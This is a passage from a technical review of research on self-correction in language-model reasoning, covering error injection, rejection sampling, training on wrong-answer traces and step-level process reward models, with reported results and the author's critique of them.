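Ye and colleagues' models had seen only these problems, whereas most language models start from ordinary text, in which people sometimes correct themselves. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 partly trained versions of the OLMo-2 models on six sets of tasks. The researchers gave each version a flawed solution followed by "Wait,". In 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task set, the model recovered from at least one planted error, and in 154 it recovered from at least one of its own. This is a low bar,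 since one success was enough for a combination to count. On one coding task, the models began to point out their own errors earlier in training than they began to fix them, which fits the gap between detection and correction.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Their probes detected errors in three-digit addition with over 90% accuracy, and in the steps of word problems with over 80% accuracy. But when the researchers prompted the model to redo the steps a probe had flagged, it corrected at most 11% of the wrong ones and made no correct steps wrong.

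In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated the ability to correct an error from the tendency to do so by presenting the same wrong statement as either the user's or the model's own. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, accuracy averaged 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared as the model's own. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference without any training. Tsui attributes the difference to the training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however", compared with 30 and 170 in two sets of traces from reasoning models.

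Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 traces from reasoning models. On word problems with a planted error in the model's own text, accuracy rose from at most 3% to 36%. This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, whose LoRA runs failed with far more data. The most likely explanation is that Llama had already learned from ordinary text how to correct errors, and the training only had to elicit that ability. This might also be why some models can learn long reasoning from as few as 800 traces. But planted errors are easy to correct. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had written them, they corrected only 4% to 11%.

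In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) also found that models had trouble correcting their own errors. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku grids. They trained one version of each model only on correct solutions. In the other version's training data, a fifth of the solutions contained masked errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. Training on these corrections added less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two models and nothing for the third.

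The models had learned to catch planted errors, but mostly not their own. On Sudoku, the Qwen model flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the kind it naturally made. On multiplication, it flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and when a correction failed, the models often repeated the wrong step. The planted errors were realistic, since the program that produced them could reproduce at least 95% of the natural ones exactly. The two kinds probably differ in where they occur. A model that gets a sum wrong is likely to get it wrong again when it checks, while a randomly planted error usually falls where the model would have been right. Ye and colleagues' problems avoid this difficulty because the arithmetic is easy and the mistake is visible from what is missing in the text.

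By their stated settings, Ye and colleagues also trained on far more tokens than Wu and colleagues, about 39 billion for the shorter problems compared with at most 41 million. The later failure is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that full fine-tuning works when there is enough data. Two smaller studies don't settle the matter. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on verified corrections. The models became better at predicting the corrections but not reliably better at recovering from errors, though the test had at most 25 questions per model. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on solutions that began with an error. The resulting model solved 24 of 100 problems after a flawed start, and a model trained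 with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 19, a difference well within chance.

The best evidence that corrections help larger models comes from Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEMMA*. They fine-tuned models on either about 89,000 solutions in which an error is followed by a correction or about as many error-free solutions. GPT-4o wrote both the corrections and the error-free solutions. Llama-3-8B averaged 62.4% on seven mathematics tests after training on the solutions with corrections and 58.3% after training on the error-free ones. DeepSeekMath-7B averaged 70.1% and 65.2%. With corrections, Llama scored about 7 points higher on the two tests that matched the training problems and 3 points higher on the other five, whereas Ye and colleagues found a benefit only on unfamiliar lengths. The two sets had similar numbers of solutions but not necessarily of tokens. Solutions with corrections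 are usually longer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra text.

Accuracy depended on which errors were used and how soon they were corrected. When Pan and colleagues used only errors that the student model had made, accuracy on the competition problems in MATH was 32.1%, compared with 31.8% from error-free solutions. Adding errors that GPT-4o had made on purpose raised it to 38.3%, which is evidence against the view that a model should learn mainly from its own mistakes. Accuracy fell to 22.8% when the flawed attempt continued to its wrong answer before the correction, instead of stopping at the first wrong step. Uncorrected mistakes also did modest harm in *Shape of Thought* (2025), where making a quarter of the training traces completely flawed lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

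## Keeping only solutions with the right answer

Most developers use rejection sampling rather than writing corrections into their training data. They train only on solutions with the right final answer. This doesn't change the text of the traces they keep, but it determines which traces and which problems the model learns from, and both can change how much doubt the model later expresses.

### The self-training loop

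Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every problem in a training set.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answers match the known ones.
3. For each problem that the model got wrong, the researchers prompt it again with the correct answer as a hint, and it writes new reasoning that leads there.
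4. They fine-tune the model on the solutions from both passes, leaving out the hints, and begin the next round with the new model.

Without the third step, problems that the model always fails would never enter the training data. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, compares the gains from STaR to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

However, the hint adds a second form of cleaning. Kim and colleagues found that a model expresses far less doubt when its prompt contains the full solution. STaR supplies only the final answer, which may have a weaker effect, but every hinted trace is for a problem the model had just failed, where some doubt would have been appropriate. These traces may also misrepresent how the model would reach the answer, which is a matter of honesty as well as accuracy.

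The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. When a question has few possible answers, such as yes or no, bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck, and the filter keeps it.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups two later methods with STaR. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a model samples several solutions to each problem, with no hint, and trains only on those that reach the right answer. ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues, 2023) repeats the sampling and training. "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden data and fitting a model to the estimate. In ReST-EM, sampling and filtering estimate the hidden data, which are the traces that lead to right answers, and fine-tuning fits the model to them.

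### What the filter does to doubt

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, treat filtering as a reweighting of the model's own distribution. Let π(z | x) be the probability that the model writes trace z for problem x. Let r(z) be 1 if the trace ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the model's overall chance of success on the problem. The surviving traces then follow the distribution

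π′(z | x) = π(z | x) · r(z) / p(x)

This is the old distribution restricted to traces that reach the right answer. Wrong traces get probability zero, and the probability of every right trace grows by the same factor, 1 / p(x), which is 2.5 on a problem the model solves 40% of the time. Right traces keep their relative probabilities, so the filter does not favour the direct solution to the divisibility problem over the one containing "Wait, maybe". On a single problem, the share of traces with doubt changes only if those traces are right more or less often than the others.

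Suppose that half of a model's traces for some problem contain doubt, and that traces with doubt reach the right answer 40% of the time while the others do so 80% of the time. Keeping only the correct traces out of 100 leaves 20 with doubt and 40 without, so the share with doubt falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the next model writes doubt at that rate and each kind of trace succeeds as often as before, the share falls to 1/5 in the second round and 1/9 in the third. Each round halves the odds that a trace contains doubt, because traces with doubt succeed half as often as those without.

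The continued decline depends on the assumption about success rates. A model that copied π′ exactly would always be right on this problem after one round, so the second filter would remove nothing and the share would stay at 1/3. The share keeps falling only if the model learns the style of the surviving traces more readily than their correctness. That could easily happen if each round brought new problems of the same kind.

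The example also leaves open whether doubt causes the failures. It may only mark traces that are already in trouble, and then writing less of it would not help. To see how the filter treats doubt at a particular point in a trace, let V(h) be the chance of ending with the right answer after the text h. The filtered probability of the next token a is

π′(a | h) = π(a | h) · V(h, a) / V(h)

So the filter makes "Wait" more probable wherever writing it improves the chance of success. Suppose half of a model's solutions to the divisibility problem reach the premature 70. The model then writes "Wait" with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops. If 80% of the solutions with "Wait" recover, and every solution that avoids the mistake succeeds, then "Wait" follows 70 in every surviving solution that reached it. The share of all traces that express doubt rises from 15% before filtering to 19% after.

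Filtering by answer therefore removes doubt from a problem's traces only when the traces with doubt reach a wrong answer more often than those without. Traces with doubt were wrong more often in Pandey and colleagues' data, but probably in part because harder questions lead to more doubt, and difficulty has a separate effect.

Hard problems yield fewer correct traces, so they make up less of the training set after filtering. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of easy problems, which the model solves 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. The model expresses doubt in 20% of its traces on easy problems and 80% on hard ones, and within each group, traces with doubt are as likely to be correct as traces without it. Half of all traces contain doubt before filtering, but only 26% do afterwards, because 90% of the remaining traces come from easy problems. With 16 attempts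 per problem, each hard problem also has a 19% chance of yielding no correct traces and dropping out of the training set.

Real problem sets can be about as uneven. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, sampled solutions to a large set of mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. Developers can partly correct the imbalance by keeping the same number of traces for every problem. That doesn't help when a problem has no right traces, which is when STaR uses its hint.

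### Does the loop make a model narrower?

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran the loop on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on a dataset's own solutions. In every later round they sampled 50 answers per problem and trained on the correct ones. Single-attempt accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama-2-7B improved from 41.6% to 53.9%.

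Wu and colleagues also looked more closely at Mistral-7B, with less encouraging results. They took the problems that the model failed before self-training but solved after it, and gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once. This is expected from the formula for the filter, because filtering can only raise the probability of what a model already writes. Both right and wrong solutions also became less varied with each round, whether measured by distinct word sequences, meaning or distinct equations.

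After self-training on the school problems, the model also did worse on less familiar algebra problems from MATH, a harder set taken from competitions. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a right solution to a wrong one, raised the overall algebra score but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems. The researchers suggest that the loss of variety caused these failures. That is possible, but they did not report a control trained for as many rounds on unfiltered solutions. Long training on a single dataset might have done the same damage without any filter.

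Song and colleagues got a different result with Qwen-1.5-7B on the same school problems. Pass@k for large k fell from round to round when the model graded its own solutions, and also when a 72-billion-parameter model graded them. It did not fall when the researchers kept only solutions that matched the true answers. They argue that an imperfect grader accepts some wrong answers and that training then concentrates on those answers.

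The two groups probably disagree because they used different measures. Wu and colleagues measured how varied the text was, while Song and colleagues measured pass@k. A model that used to solve a problem in three ways and now always uses one of them has lost variety, but its pass@k has not fallen. An imperfect grader can't explain the disagreement, because Wu and colleagues also filtered by the true answers. Moon and colleagues' result on the number puzzles agrees with Song and colleagues', since ordinary self-training on correct traces left pass@32 almost unchanged.

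The filter itself should not reduce variety among right solutions, because it preserves their relative probabilities. A more likely cause of any loss is limited sampling. A right solution with a probability of 1% has about a 60% chance of not appearing among 50 samples, and if it doesn't appear, training on the other solutions makes it even rarer. Developers could reduce this loss by sampling more, without keeping any wrong answers.

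### Training on the discarded traces

Training on the discarded traces is a more direct way to find out what is lost by filtering. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, did this with traces that Qwen3-8B generated for mathematics problems and for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They sorted the traces by whether the final answer matched the reference answer and dropped any longer than 8,192 tokens. They then took equal numbers of both kinds, about 3,600 of each for mathematics and 8,700 of each for MMLU.

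They fine-tuned five models on the right-answer traces, the wrong-answer traces or both. The table gives average scores in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The general tests are MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Training traces | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.95 | 44.49 | 43.03 |
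| Mathematics, right answers | 53.51 | 51.44 | 50.99 |
| Mathematics, wrong answers | 53.48 | 66.19 | 55.40 |
| Mathematics, both | 52.66 | 65.60 | 55.17 |
| MMLU, right answers | 50.44 | 64.96 | 57.29 |
| MMLU, wrong answers | 54.05 | 62.16 | 58.00 |
| MMLU, both | 50.46 | 65.20 | 57.47 |

This model did as well on mathematics after training on wrong-answer mathematics traces as after training on right-answer ones, and it scored almost 15 points higher on general reasoning. Across the five models, that advantage ranged from 10 to 15 points. Training on both kinds together gave nearly all of the benefit, but the combined set was twice as large.

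Training on wrong-answer traces also left the model less certain while it reasoned. In its own reasoning, average entropy per token was 34% higher on mathematics and 37% higher on other tasks than after training on right-answer traces. The model wrote "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, and wrote fewer digits. It also did better on unfamiliar tasks, with a higher pass@k for every k from 4 to 32. But the researchers did not measure calibration, and higher entropy does not show that a model is uncertain about the right things. It might only reflect training text that was harder to predict.

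Tian and colleagues read too much into one detail of the entropy results. On unfamiliar tasks, the model trained on right answers was less certain while writing its answer than while reasoning, which they call a "structural collapse". But the entropy of the answers was almost the same for the two models (0.76 and 0.78). The pattern reversed because the model trained on right answers had become so certain while reasoning.

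### How wrong were the wrong answers?

Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of wrong solutions. They argue that right solutions resemble one another while wrong ones fail in many ways, so a model can't fit the wrong ones with a few shortcuts and has to learn reasoning that works more widely. To support this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify each wrong-answer trace by type of error.

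The counts undermine the explanation, at least for mathematics. Gemini put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces, or 71%, in a category called "Evaluation System", which covers cases where the reference answer was wrong or the checking program misread a right answer. If Gemini's labels are accurate, fewer than a third of the "wrong" traces contained an error of reasoning or presentation that explains the mismatch. Gemini may have been too lenient, since a grader can be swayed by a fluent solution and wrongly blame the reference. Even so, the mathematics experiment isn't a clean comparison of right and wrong reasoning.

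Some of the errors were real. In one published trace, Qwen3-8B has to find a car's average speed from a graph whose vertical axis is labeled 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160 on every second grid line. It counts each grid line as 40 miles instead of 20, finds a distance of 320 miles in five hours, and answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32. The rest of the reasoning is sound. The trace also contains "Wait, is that right?" and several checks, but they all rely on the same misreading. A model could learn a good deal about averages from this trace, but it could also learn, to a lesser extent, to make checks that don't work.

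If mistakes do not explain the 15 points, the form of the answers might. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would give about 10%. It must often have written answers that the scoring program could not read. After training on right-answer mathematics traces, its MMLU score dropped to 42% while its MMLU-Pro score rose to 23%. A change in how the model writes its answers could move the two scores in opposite directions, which a change in knowledge or reasoning would hardly do. The wrong-answer set probably contained more answers in unusual forms, because checkers misread those. Training on them may have left the models more flexible on tests that require a letter instead of a number.

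Answer form is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The medical test is also multiple-choice, and Qwen2.5-7B gained only 3 points there from wrong-answer traces, compared with 21 on MMLU-Pro. Difficulty and length might account for some of the rest. A model's wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, and Tian and colleagues do not report matching the two sets by problem or, apart from the upper limit, by length. Harder problems and longer traces would also explain why the loss fell more slowly on the wrong-answer set, which they take as a sign that variety was preventing overfitting.

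Their checkpoints give little evidence of overfitting. Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% on MMLU-Pro after 5 passes through the right-answer traces and 33% after 20. If the model had been learning narrow shortcuts, we would expect its score to fall. When trained on wrong-answer traces, it already scored 44% after 5 passes.

Training on MMLU is a better test of whether models learn anything from mistakes. Gemini attributed only 23% of those wrong-answer traces to the evaluation system, and nearly half to faulty logic. Both the right-answer and wrong-answer sets also consisted of answers to multiple-choice questions, so the form of the answer should have differed less. When models trained on MMLU were tested on mathematics, wrong-answer traces had an average advantage of 2 points, compared with 12 points when models trained on mathematics were tested on general reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B showed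 no advantage. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points, but 2.5 of those came from solving four more problems in one 40-problem competition. On the general tests, which matched the training data, right-answer traces were better for all four Qwen models, by 2 to 5 points.

This makes the study weak evidence that a model benefits from seeing wrong reasoning, but stronger evidence that filtering by answer discards a lot of good material, partly because the filter makes mistakes. A developer who reads "71% evaluation errors" should probably fix the checker before concluding that training on errors helps.

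### Using the whole set

Tian and colleagues also propose a way to train on everything, called GLOW (gain-based loss weighting). It ignores whether an answer was right and gives more weight to examples that the model is slow to learn. If Δ is the fall in an example's loss since the previous pass through the data, its weight is

w = α · (1 − σ(βΔ))

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss has fallen by 0.1 gets 0.23. Early in training, wrong-answer traces made up as much as 75% to 80% of the examples that GLOW favoured most. Their share later drifted towards a half.

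GLOW did better than plain training on the same mixed data for every model, both training sets and all three groups of tests. The gains were mostly modest. For Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics traces, the average rose from 52.7% to 55.2% on mathematics and from 65.6% to 67.3% on general reasoning. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning on school problems, when the model scored 76.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.8% for one that started from plain training. Entropy during reasoning also rose. But the method would favour any text that is slow to learn, even if it is only long or unusual, so these results do not show that the errors caused the improvement.

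*Shape of Thought* makes a better-controlled comparison, in which right-answer and wrong-answer traces came largely from the same problems. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers randomly picked one right and one wrong solution where both existed. They also trained models on the human-written solutions that came with the datasets. The scores are for Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Human-written | Wrong answers | Right answers |
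|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| School word problems | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Python programming | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | (none) | 16% | 36% |

Training on a model's wrong-answer traces worked better than training on correct human solutions in all three tests that had both, probably because of style. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions to the competition problems and about 0.58 on the model-written ones, so the human text was much less like its own writing. When the larger Gemma rewrote the human solutions in its own words, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. Human solutions are therefore a poor baseline for judging how much wrong answers harm training.

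Training on wrong-answer traces usually gave worse results than training on right-answer traces from the same model. The exception was the school problems, where wrong-answer traces led by 2 points, but only when each model's best checkpoint was used. Averaged over checkpoints, the two tied at 30%. Wrong-answer traces fell furthest behind on Countdown, where a solution has to hit its target exactly. Each model was tested only on the kind of problem it had trained on, so these results do not contradict Tian and colleagues' findings on unfamiliar tasks, but they do suggest that filtering for right answers is worthwhile on familiar ones.

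A final answer is also only a rough indicator of how good the reasoning was. The researchers read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and four of the right-answer traces had reached their answers by wrong steps.

### Joining failed attempts to a successful one

A wrong-answer trace presents a mistaken solution with no cue to reconsider it. Deng and colleagues' method, trajectory fusion, places one or more of these discarded traces before a correct solution, with a stock phrase of reflection after each failed attempt. This restores both the failed search and an explicit signal to try again, which the filter had removed.

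For each problem, the method includes α · r · u failed attempts, rounded down and capped, where r is the share of attempts that failed and u is the number of different wrong answers among them. If 8 of 16 attempts failed with four different answers and α = 1, the example contains two failed attempts. The method takes these from the most common wrong answers and uses a short trace for each. A problem that the teacher always solves gets an ordinary clean example.

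The baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, used the same problems and correct traces. With 15,000 examples, Llama-3-8B averaged 27.9% on six mathematics tests after ordinary filtering and 34.0% after fusion. With 100,000 examples, the gap shrank to about 3 points. For DeepSeekMath-7B, fusion added 3 points with the smaller set and 2 with the larger. Fusion also helped with long traces from a reasoning model. Trained on these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.8% over 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, compared with 36.7% after ordinary filtering.

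As with LEMMA, the fused examples are longer than the clean ones, so the model trains on more text and also tends to write more at test time. One comparison by Deng and colleagues partly controls for length. They held the average number of failed attempts at about 1.1 and varied only which attempts were used. Llama scored 43.2% on MATH when trained on attempts with different wrong answers, and 40.7% when the attempts repeated the most common wrong answer. The higher-scoring model also wrote a third less text. So the content of the failed attempts seems to matter, not only their length.

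Pan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when a flawed attempt ran to its wrong answer before the correction. That is hard to reconcile with the results from Deng and colleagues, who used the same base model, trained on every token of whole failed attempts, and saw an improvement. The two groups used different teachers and different problems, and in Deng and colleagues' training examples, each failed attempt was followed by a complete new solution. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

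Deng and colleagues also did not test fused examples without the phrases of reflection, so it is unclear whether the phrases contributed anything beyond the failed attempts. Their models did learn to use such phrases, which became more frequent over training while the solutions became shorter. But the researchers dropped the problems that the teacher never solved, so every failed attempt in the training data eventually led to a right answer, and the models saw no example of a search that ended with the answer still in doubt.

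## Grading each step: does process supervision punish exploration?

A filter that checks only the final answer lets some faulty reasoning through. In a 2022 example, a model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct answer, 12. Process supervision, which grades every step, can catch such a mistake, but it may also penalise a guess that the model later takes back.

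### What the first labels meant

The face-mask example comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022). The researchers gave annotators a school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the right solution "without undoing that step". The researchers labelled every step before the mistake correct, and the mistake and every step after it incorrect. They then trained a process reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution so far was correct. An outcome reward model instead learns only from whether the final answer was right.

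This definition penalises ordinary search. In the Countdown puzzle with a target of 16, the step 22 − 11 = 11 is arithmetically correct, but it leaves 18 and 11, which cannot make 16. The model has to undo the step, so the definition counts it as a major mistake. If the model then returned to the earlier point and finished correctly, those steps would count as incorrect too.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), an OpenAI study, used a milder definition. Its labelers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In practice, neutral also covered poor suggestions that were technically valid, which would probably include 22 − 11 = 11. The study treated neutral steps as good, but labeling stopped at the first negative step, partly to limit costs. The roughly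 800,000 labels therefore include no step that follows an error, so the reward model was trained without examples of successful corrections.

The step labels worked well for choosing among finished solutions. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 solutions per problem, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. But Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions on these grades, so their results don't show how such training affects a model.

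### Faulty reasoning behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues did train on step grades. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong and the percentage of right answers that had at least one faulty step. Each answer came from 96 sampled solutions.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
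| Own solutions, filtered by final answer | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions, filtered by final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human-written, then step-graded solutions | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

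The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The last three rows are effectively tied on this measure, so most of the improvement came from the human-written solutions and from having a reward model of either kind. The outcome reward model had learned to check steps, although it was trained on whether the final answer was correct. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and final-answer correctness only 77%.

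The last row is the most relevant to cleaning. At each point in a solution, the process reward model chose the best of 96 candidate steps, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the resulting traces. A trace built this way should contain few steps that need retracting. When the fine-tuned model gave a single answer without any reward model, it was wrong 34.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% after filtering by final answer. On unfamiliar pre-algebra problems, all the models were wrong 60% to 70% of the time, with no clear trend by type of supervision. This strict cleaning did no visible harm, but the labelled solutions averaged only about six steps, so they contained little search to remove.

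### The cost of a rejected guess

To rank or filter whole traces, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which, if the steps are independent, gives the probability that every step is correct. Suppose a trace has five steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, and the third is a guess that is later rejected. The table compares this trace with a version without the guess, and with a mediocre solution whose four steps all score 0.8.

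| Rule | With the rejected guess | Without it | Mediocre solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Only the last score ranks the corrected trace above the mediocre one. The product also penalises length, since 30 steps with a score of 0.95 each multiply to 0.21. The minimum avoids this, but a single rejected guess then determines the score of the whole trace. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the choice between product and minimum hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 77.4% and 78.2%. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, still uses the minimum.

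Changing the rule helps only if the scores can recover after an error. A reward model that had learned Uesato and colleagues' labels well would also give the last two steps low scores, because they come after a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) similarly defines a partial trace as wrong once it contains an error, no matter what steps follow.

However, a rejected guess need not score 0.2. One of Lightman and colleagues' problems asks for a positive odd number t below 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 23. The solution that their reward model ranked highest tries t + 1 = 3, notes that this fails, and then tries t + 1 = 5. That gives t = 4, which the solution rejects because it is even, before reaching the correct answer, 17. Every statement in the solution is true because it presents the guesses as trials, whereas "So the answer is 70" is false whatever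 comes after it. Such labels penalise premature claims more than search, and a model trained on them might learn to present its guesses as guesses. That would make it more honest, but the study could not show this effect because it did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labeled the steps automatically. A second model writes several continuations from each step of a solution. The soft label is the share that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. The soft label thus estimates V(h), the chance of success from that point.

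These labels penalize mistakes less when the model can repair them. In the divisibility problem, suppose again that the model follows the premature 70 with "Wait" 30% of the time and that 80% of those attempts recover. The chance of success after 70 is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With eight continuations, the soft label averages 0.24, but the hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, which has a probability of 1 − 0.76⁸ ≈ 89%.

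On 160 steps that Wang and colleagues graded by hand, hard labels based on four continuations were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because more wrong steps led to a right answer at least once. The labels were still good enough for reinforcement learning to improve Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on school problems, compared with 81.8% using an outcome reward model and 79.0% using rejection sampling. On competition problems, it improved from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using the outcome reward model and 29.9% using rejection sampling.

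In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the leniency as a defect, arguing that a step is right or wrong regardless of which model continues from it. They had a language model read each successful continuation. If the continuation succeeded only by revising an earlier step, they counted it as a failure for that step. This raised the reward model's F1 score for finding errors, which combines its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions, from 30.4 to 44.3. Further rounds of training, in which the reward model revised doubtful labels, raised the score to 57.4. But when that final version chose among eight solutions, it was right 75.9% of the time on average, barely more than a majority vote (75.8%).

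Xie and colleagues are right to correct the labels if the aim is to locate errors. For choosing training traces, however, the correction has the drawback of removing the credit a guess received for being easy to retract.

### Reward models for traces that correct themselves

Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it, and older reward models are more likely to reject a correct solution when this happens. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these reward models on solutions with right answers. Math-Shepherd's model judged 79% of the error-free solutions correct, but only 27% of those that contained a mistake and its correction. The rates were 93% and 59% for Skywork's model, and 98% and 88% for Qwen's, which did best. A developer who filtered long traces with either of the weaker two would discard many examples of successful self-correction.

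Yang and colleagues therefore labelled steps beyond the first error. A wrong step is labelled wrong even if the model later retracts it, and so is any step that builds on it. A step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is labelled right. In the longer solution to the divisibility problem, the claim that the answer is 70 would be wrong, and everything from "Wait" onwards would be right. They also scored each solution by its last step, so the retracted 70 would not lower its score.

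With 64 solutions to choose from, their reward model chose correctly on 81.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 77.8% for the next best. On AIME 2024 it tied with Math-Shepherd's at 26.7%. The comparison used only each reward model's score for the last step, which may have put models designed to use the minimum or product of the step scores at a disadvantage.

A control experiment suggests that the new labels were useful mainly because there were more of them. Training on the same solutions without any labels after the first error gave 78.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 79.2% with all the labels. Adding solutions until the number of labels matched raised the first-error version to 79.2% as well. On AIME 2024, the full labels still led, but only by one or two problems out of 30. Labels on corrections evidently make good training data, but this experiment doesn't show that they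 are better than other labels.

Other recent designs also give credit for recovery. *VersaPRM* (2025) allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake, and accepts a logical approach even if it leads in the wrong direction. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses continuations to grade steps, and counts a step as good if no continuation succeeded before it and at least half succeed after it. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning scheme in which a right answer always earns the full reward, and the position of the first error matters only when the answer is wrong.

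Step grading can add corrections to the training data. In *LogicTrack* (2026), a formal logic solver checks each step. When a step fails, the model returns to the last verified point and tries again with a short account of the failure. The fine-tuning data includes this backtracking.

### Learning from wrong steps

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used step grades to help two 7-billion-parameter models learn from wrong solutions to school and competition problems. For each step of a wrong solution, they estimated the chance that at least one of five continuations would succeed, then found the first step where this chance was lowest. They used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer a correct solution to the wrong one up to that step.

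The result matched training on eight times as many synthetic problems with solutions from stronger models. Rejection sampling alone matched training on twice as many. The eightfold gain depends on choosing the steps this way, since pairing whole right and wrong solutions at random brought no improvement. Pass@5 also rose, so the training did not just make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within five attempts.

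The method singles out steps from which the model cannot recover and is lenient towards the rest. After the premature 70, at least one of five continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.76⁵ = 0.75, which is probably not the lowest probability in a failed solution. The estimates can be misleading, though. In an artificial path-finding task, a model that had memorised its training examples gained nothing, because its bad steps already had high estimated chances of success.

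Setlur and colleagues also mixed steps that usually lead to a wrong answer into traces with right answers. Fine-tuning on these traces made the model worse, and it often produced more such steps. Mistakes in the training data had raised accuracy in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but a marker and a correction followed each of those mistakes. A reward model that removes uncorrected mistakes is therefore useful, but if it also removes corrected ones, the student loses its examples of how to recover.

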